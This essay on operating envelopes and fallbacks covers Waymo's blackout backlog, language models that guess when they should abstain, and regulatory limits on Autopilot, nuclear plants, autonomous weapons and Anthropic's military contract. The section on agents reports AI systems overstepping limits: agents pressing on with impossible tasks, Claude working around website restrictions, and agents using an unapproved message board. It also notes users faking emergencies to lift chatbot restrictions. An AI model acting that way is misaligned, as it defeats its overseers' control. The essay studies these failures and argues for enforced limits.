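On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests. Staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

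In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until someone answers. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cites reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. A Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of stalled cars obstructing first responders' vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, recorded at a city hearing that the same surge delayed answers on the hotline first responders have for such cases. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

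Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A car that stops and asks for help when it is unsure is following its design. The trouble came from many cars doing so at once.

The backlog grows quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can clear them. Suppose staff can clear 30 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after half an hour 900 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 30 minutes. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, staff need 90 minutes to clear the backlog.

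There is little warning before this happens. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals at rate $\lambda$ and a capacity of $\mu$, the average time from request to answer is

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

With a capacity of 30 requests a minute, the response time is 6 seconds at 20 requests a minute, 20 seconds at 27 and a minute at 29. At 30 or more, it grows without limit. A manager who saw six-second responses on every ordinary day could easily think the system had plenty of spare capacity, although a 50% rise in requests would use it all.

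Ordinary days are also a poor guide to staffing because one event can make many cars need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten need it at any moment, and the number exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time. Enough staff to help 20 cars at once would seem ample. But a blackout can make hundreds of cars need help within the same hour. Ariane 5's two guidance units also failed together from a shared cause.

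A fallback has its own envelope, and the events that trigger it can also push it outside that envelope. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 it had more than 2,500 cars across several cities. An assumption register could have listed the fallback with a limit in requests per minute and a response, such as sending cars to park, that would start before requests began to queue.

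Smith, who wrote a first version of his comments before Waymo gave its explanation, suggested other ways the fallback could fail. A wider outage might cut the wireless links and stop requests from getting through. The cars might also reject whatever the remote workers proposed. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes the order of answering requests important. If ten cars are stuck in a line, answering the front car's request may free them all.

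Waymo's remedy was to tell the cars about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Chow's rule offers some support for this. Asking for confirmation takes a few seconds on a normal day but can block a street for half an hour during an outage, so $c$ is higher and the cars should ask less. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which is some evidence that many of the requests were unnecessary, though the figure includes crossings that a person had confirmed. But the rule only minimises total cost, and taken literally it would have the cars accept a greater risk of hitting someone because the staff were busy. That risk should have a fixed limit, however long the queue of requests. When crossing would exceed the limit, it is better to keep cars out of the area or park them early.

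Waiting also has limits. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock on the Fourth of July, 2026, ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The mayor then asked the state for standards on how driverless cars should cope with emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could damage roads, power and phone networks together at the same time as the city needed its fire engines.

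### Language models that answer anyway

A language model can easily decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail, but it often doesn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others omit needed information, such as a question that asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. The benchmark also includes ordinary mathematics problems with everything before the final question deleted.

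AbstentionBench tested 20 models from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to nearly none in a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Meta's Llama did barely better than small ones. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, but then gave a definite answer or invented the missing information. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

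*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, models already have part of what they need to refuse. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning.

Developers also need test questions whose answers a model can't know, but it is hard to be sure what its training data left out. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that don't exist. It reports that a model's behaviour on these reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones, so developers can generate as many questions as they need.

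### Training a model to fall back

The usual reward in training explains much of the guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, declining scores the same as an error, so $c$ in Chow's rule is 1. The chance of error can't exceed 1, so the model should always guess.

The obvious fix is to give declining a reward $g$ between 0 and 1, which makes $c$ equal to $1-g$. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this often goes wrong. They trained a small network to solve mazes that also contained an easily reached safe square. With a standard method and a reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the network stopped using it. At 0.3 or more, it went there every time instead of solving the maze. Early in training the network seldom solves a maze, so the safe square gives a higher average reward. Once the network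 nearly always goes there, it has almost no solved mazes to learn from.

Their alternative is to maximise

$$(1-g)\log p_S + g\log(1-p_E)$$

for each problem, where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the pressure to keep trying never disappears. Suppose the model solves a certain problem half the time when it tries, and $g$ is 0.8. Chow's rule would always decline, because a 50% chance of error is above 0.2. This formula is highest when the model tries 40% of the time, which holds its errors on that problem to 20% and still produces some successes.

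Arora and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, and used a sentence in the prompt to set how cautious it should be. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined nearly three-quarters of the problems. About two-thirds of the answers it did give were right, up from roughly one in five. Someone who wants a few answers to rely on would prefer the cautious setting, but it doesn't help someone who needs the other problems solved.

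The training was in mathematics, but some of the caution carried over to AbstentionBench. A score combining the precision and recall of abstentions rose from 0.472 at a low caution setting to 0.677 at the highest. A standard model of the same size and family scored 0.590.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, the model could fall back by making safe moves until its turns ran out. With $g$ at 0.5 it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained only to win. That second model made most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble was its last chance of a reward. At $g=0.25$ wins fell slightly, so the improvement depends on the value of $g$. The researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where falling back may mean undoing an hour's changes to a database.

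### Agents at a dead end

An agent's task can become impossible halfway through. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) created such tasks by hiding a tool that the agent needed, and tested nine models. The best still carried on in 23.5% of the impossible tasks, often using two to five times as many tokens as stopping early would have taken. Carrying on can do worse than waste computing, because an agent that can't finish in the permitted way may look for another way, as Claude did in 2026 when it worked around restrictions on real websites.

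*ScopeBench* (2026) tests for this behaviour. In each task, the agent can produce what the user asked for only by taking a particular action. The instructions forbid that action formally in one version of the task and casually in another, while a third version states no limits, so the action is allowed. Testers can compare the versions to see how much the limit itself restrains the agent.

An agent that completes a restricted task has broken the limit, but one that fails may have either stopped as it should or tried to break the limit and failed. If 20 agents in 100 finish the task and another 15 try a forbidden route without success, the completion rate is 20% but the violation rate is 35%. Testers have to read the record of each agent's actions to find the other 15. A company that counts only successful breaches in its own logs would also underestimate the problem.

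Because a written limit depends on the agent's cooperation, Hsu and colleagues want software to block forbidden actions at their highest tier of autonomy. The block has to cover every route the agent can reach, including unexpected ones like the unapproved message board that OpenAI's supposedly separate agents found. A blocked agent also still has whatever incentive it learned for finishing the task. Giving it a permitted way to stop, and training it to prefer that to a workaround, should make the block easier to enforce. For the shop's agent, this could be a button that passes the customer to a member of staff, as long as the shop has enough staff to cope if every customer's refund fails at once.

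## Who can forbid use outside the envelope

The online shop can raise its agent's £100 refund limit because it controls the software that enforces the limit. Many operators are in a similar position. If they want to keep operating past a limit, safety depends on whether someone else can stop them, such as the equipment's maker, a regulator, their own superiors or a supplier.

### Tesla's Autopilot

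Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. SAE International classes this as level 2, where the human is still responsible for the driving. Tesla told owners which roads Autopilot was meant for, but let them decide where to use it.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed. BloombergNEF reports that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with intersections like this one, but the software still allowed automated steering at up to 90 mph. The NTSB asked carmakers to make such systems unavailable on roads they weren't designed for. This was technically feasible, since General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017,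 works only on roads the company has mapped.

PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reports that, four years later, Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations. It had, however, told NTSB investigators looking into a very similar Florida crash in 2019 that ODD limits don't apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. A driver can see roadworks that a map leaves out, but Tesla's position makes the driver responsible for checking that $e$ is inside $E$, and Tesla knows far more about $E$ than the driver does.

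The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can force a recall. NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021 and closed it in April 2024. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, NHTSA looked at 956 crashes but set aside more than half, for reasons such as missing data or another party's fault. It concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a feature that drivers could use so freely. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. Warnings hadn't prevented that misuse, though without a comparison of miles driven, the crash count can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

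In December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. According to the remedy quoted by Teslarati, a software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering outside controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autopilot outside those highways.

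By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure does not measure how well the update works. Quartz reports that when Consumer Reports tested an updated car with the cabin camera covered and one hand resting on the wheel, the car gave no warning to pay attention. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024, partly because of crashes involving updated cars. It noted that one of the changes was off by default on cars already on the road, and that drivers could switch it on or off while driving.

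A court can also make a manufacturer pay damages after a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

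Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. If the verdict survives, it will give carmakers a financial reason to block misuse, but it came more than six years after the crash and doesn't order Tesla to restrict anything.

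### Permission to change a nuclear plant

Operators of US nuclear plants need the regulator's approval in advance for some changes, and a rule called 10 CFR 50.59 determines which ones. It applies to changes to the plant or its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them, and to tests the report doesn't cover. An operator may go ahead without approval only if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications as they are and meets none of eight criteria. In short, the operator must ask first if the change would:

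- make an accident or an equipment malfunction more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse
- create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the calculation method that the safety report used.

Suppose an operator wants to start moving fuel 100 hours after shutdown, although its safety report assumes 150. If the technical specifications contain the 150 hours, the operator needs approval. If they don't, its engineers go through the criteria. One accident in the report is a dropped fuel assembly that releases radioactive iodine. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every 193 hours or so, and with 50 hours less to decay, there is more of it by a factor of

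$$2^{50/193} \approx 1.20$$

If iodine-131 accounts for nearly all of the dose to someone at the site boundary, the dose rises by about 20%. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses defines a "minimal" increase. Let $D$ be the present calculated dose, $\Delta D$ the increase, $L$ the regulatory limit and $G$ a lower guideline for that kind of accident. The increase is minimal if

$$\Delta D \le 0.1\,(L-D) \quad \text{and} \quad D+\Delta D \le G$$

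Take $L=300$ and $G=75$. If the present dose is 50, it rises by 10, to 60. The rise is within the allowance of 25 and the new dose is below the guideline, so the change passes both tests. If the present dose is 65, it rises by 13, to 78. The rise is within the allowance of 23.5, but the new dose is above the guideline, so the operator has to apply for a licence amendment. The engineers would also have to work through the other criteria, including the effect of the extra heat on the fuel pool's cooling.

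The guideline $G$ also protects against drift. Without it, an operator could make ten changes in a row, each using the full 10% of the remaining gap, and use up 65% of the original gap without asking permission.

The operator does this evaluation itself, keeps a written record and reports such changes to the NRC at least every two years. The NRC therefore doesn't have to approve every new valve, but the process depends on the operator noticing that something has changed. For 17 years, staff at Millstone unloaded fuel too early without anyone analysing the extra heat. The rule also covers only what the operator changes, so a worsening flood hazard doesn't trigger it.

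A regulator with licensing power can also withdraw permission to operate in part of a domain, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. NHTSA had no comparable permit to withdraw for Autopilot, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles before selling them.

### A weapon that has to stop or ask

The US military sets its own limits on autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input before continuing.

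For example, a commander might send a drone to attack radar sites inside a certain valley within the next hour. If it has found none by then, it must give up or request instructions. If navigation jamming has made it drift over the next valley, the rule works only if the drone can detect that it has left the permitted area. Such a rule would have done little to stop the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado, because the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the battery was there to shoot down missiles.

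The same organisation writes the rule, sets the limits for each mission and decides on exceptions. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need. A commander can also set a larger area.

The rule may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the directive's definitions. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.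 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passes, the department will no longer be able to drop that requirement by itself, but it will still decide which level of judgement is "appropriate".

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US military has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these prohibitions purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically and cannot directly see how the military uses the model.

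In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

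Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In its public statement, it said that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and engage targets without a person. It also said that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and that it had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. This is an ordinary envelope claim, because the company lacks adequate evidence for $S$ in that environment and more evidence could change its mind. Ideally the company would also state an error rate, or a set of tests, at which the restriction would lapse.

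The objection to mass surveillance was mainly ethical. Anthropic argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that existing law was not written with this in mind. A more accurate Claude would weaken the objection about reliability, which test results could settle. It would also make the surveillance objection more pressing, and that one needs a decision by legislators or voters.

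The two arguments overlapped. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a reliability problem. The public statement also said that autonomous weapons need proper oversight, which accuracy alone would not provide.

The department said it had no interest in either use. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that its spokesman asked only for permission to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". The department objected to a private company having a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk, even without intent to sabotage.

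The department's most specific complaint was about exceptions. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role of this kind. The complaint is still reasonable. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, which is too little time to call a supplier.

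Michael's memo also suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it.

The courts have reached opposite results under two procurement laws. On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk. The judge added that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude under a separate 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that there was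 "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department may keep Claude out of its systems, and since January its policy has been to require that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

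Neither case was about whether Claude can select targets reliably. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the appeals judges suggested at a hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the exclusion. A supplier's candour about how its model fails might therefore be used against it, even though the government conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If suppliers conclude that they could lose all their government work by stating a limit, some will probably state fewer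 limits.

A supplier's refusal also covers only its own product. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. If $k$ suppliers could do the job and each would refuse independently with probability $q$, the chance that all of them refuse is $q^k$. With five suppliers and $q = 0.5$, that chance is about 3%.

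### The European approach

The EU's AI Act divides the responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider has to state the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as proper use, so it couldn't adopt Tesla's position that the user is responsible for the operating conditions. The instructions are in effect a written envelope, because they have to give the system's accuracy and describe known circumstances that could create risks.

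Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also covers companies that move a system to a new purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This places the burden on the party that changed $E$, much as the nuclear rule does. But the Act doesn't normally require a regulator's permission for the change. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider checks its own compliance.

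Most of this is not yet in force. An amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a deployer who ignores the instructions may break a contract or another law, but not these parts of the Act.

### Hard limits and emergencies

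These arrangements differ in how easily an operator can carry on and in what they allow in an emergency.

| | Who can object | Can the operator continue anyway? | Provision for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot before the recall | Tesla, by warning | Yes | None needed |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | The NRC | Yes, at the risk of a penalty | A separate rule lets operators depart from the licence |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's software and the chain of command | Yes, if an operator approves | Senior officials can waive reviews |
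| Anthropic's contract | Anthropic | Yes, because Anthropic can't see or block it | A call to Anthropic, by the department's account |

Operators generally want to exceed a limit for convenience or to save money, but occasionally they have a good reason. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that are real emergencies, $B$ the harm that exceeding the limit prevents in an emergency, and $H$ the average harm it causes otherwise. A hard limit is better than free choice if

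$$(1-q)\,H > q\,B$$

Suppose that 10 attempts in 1,000 are emergencies and that $B$ is 50 times $H$. A hard limit then causes $10 \times 50 = 500$ units of harm and free choice causes 990, so the hard limit does less harm. A third option is to allow the override and make the operator justify it afterwards. If that deters 90% of the unnecessary attempts and none of the emergency ones, only 99 units of harm remain. The benefit disappears if operators are so afraid of the review that they hesitate in a real emergency, or if nobody reads the justifications.

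For Autopilot, $B$ is close to zero. A driver who can't switch it on can steer by hand, so the NTSB's hard limit would have reduced safety very little. Autopilot might prevent some crashes even on roads outside its design domain, but Tesla could have tested that and extended the domain if the results were good.

In a reactor accident, $B$ can be enormous. US rules therefore let an operator depart from the licence if the action is immediately needed to protect the public and there is no immediately apparent permitted action that would protect them equally well. A licensed senior operator must approve the action, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour if it departs from its technical specifications. Similarly, in an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may break US operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and may have to explain it in writing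 later.

On 12 March 2011, Masao Yoshida, the director of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was having seawater pumped into Unit 1. No operator would do this to a healthy reactor, because salt ruins it. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told him to stop because the government had not yet agreed, but Yoshida pretended to comply and carried on. This was a sensible choice because the fresh water was running out and the fuel was overheating, and a rule requiring approval from Tokyo would have prevented it.

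Such powers can also become routine, which is why the US nuclear rule requires an immediate need and a named person's approval. An order to keep a battery in automatic mode might be right during a missile attack but dangerous a week later. An exception is safer if it expires after a few hours unless someone renews it.

A person who asks a language model for an exception may be lying. If a chatbot drops its restrictions whenever a user says that lives are at stake, attackers will say so. An identified person should therefore make the decision, and their approval should reach the software outside the conversation. Developers can also settle foreseeable exceptions in advance. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt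 the model's use to the CDC's mission, and nobody had to override a refusal during an outbreak.

The Department of War and Anthropic could have written the same kind of emergency clause into their contract. A commander would decide at once, without the phone call, then record the reason and explain it later. Anthropic can't see the department's use of Claude, so someone with access to classified records, such as the department's inspector general or a congressional committee, would have to review the exceptions. This might have addressed the concern about speed, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted no limits from any supplier.
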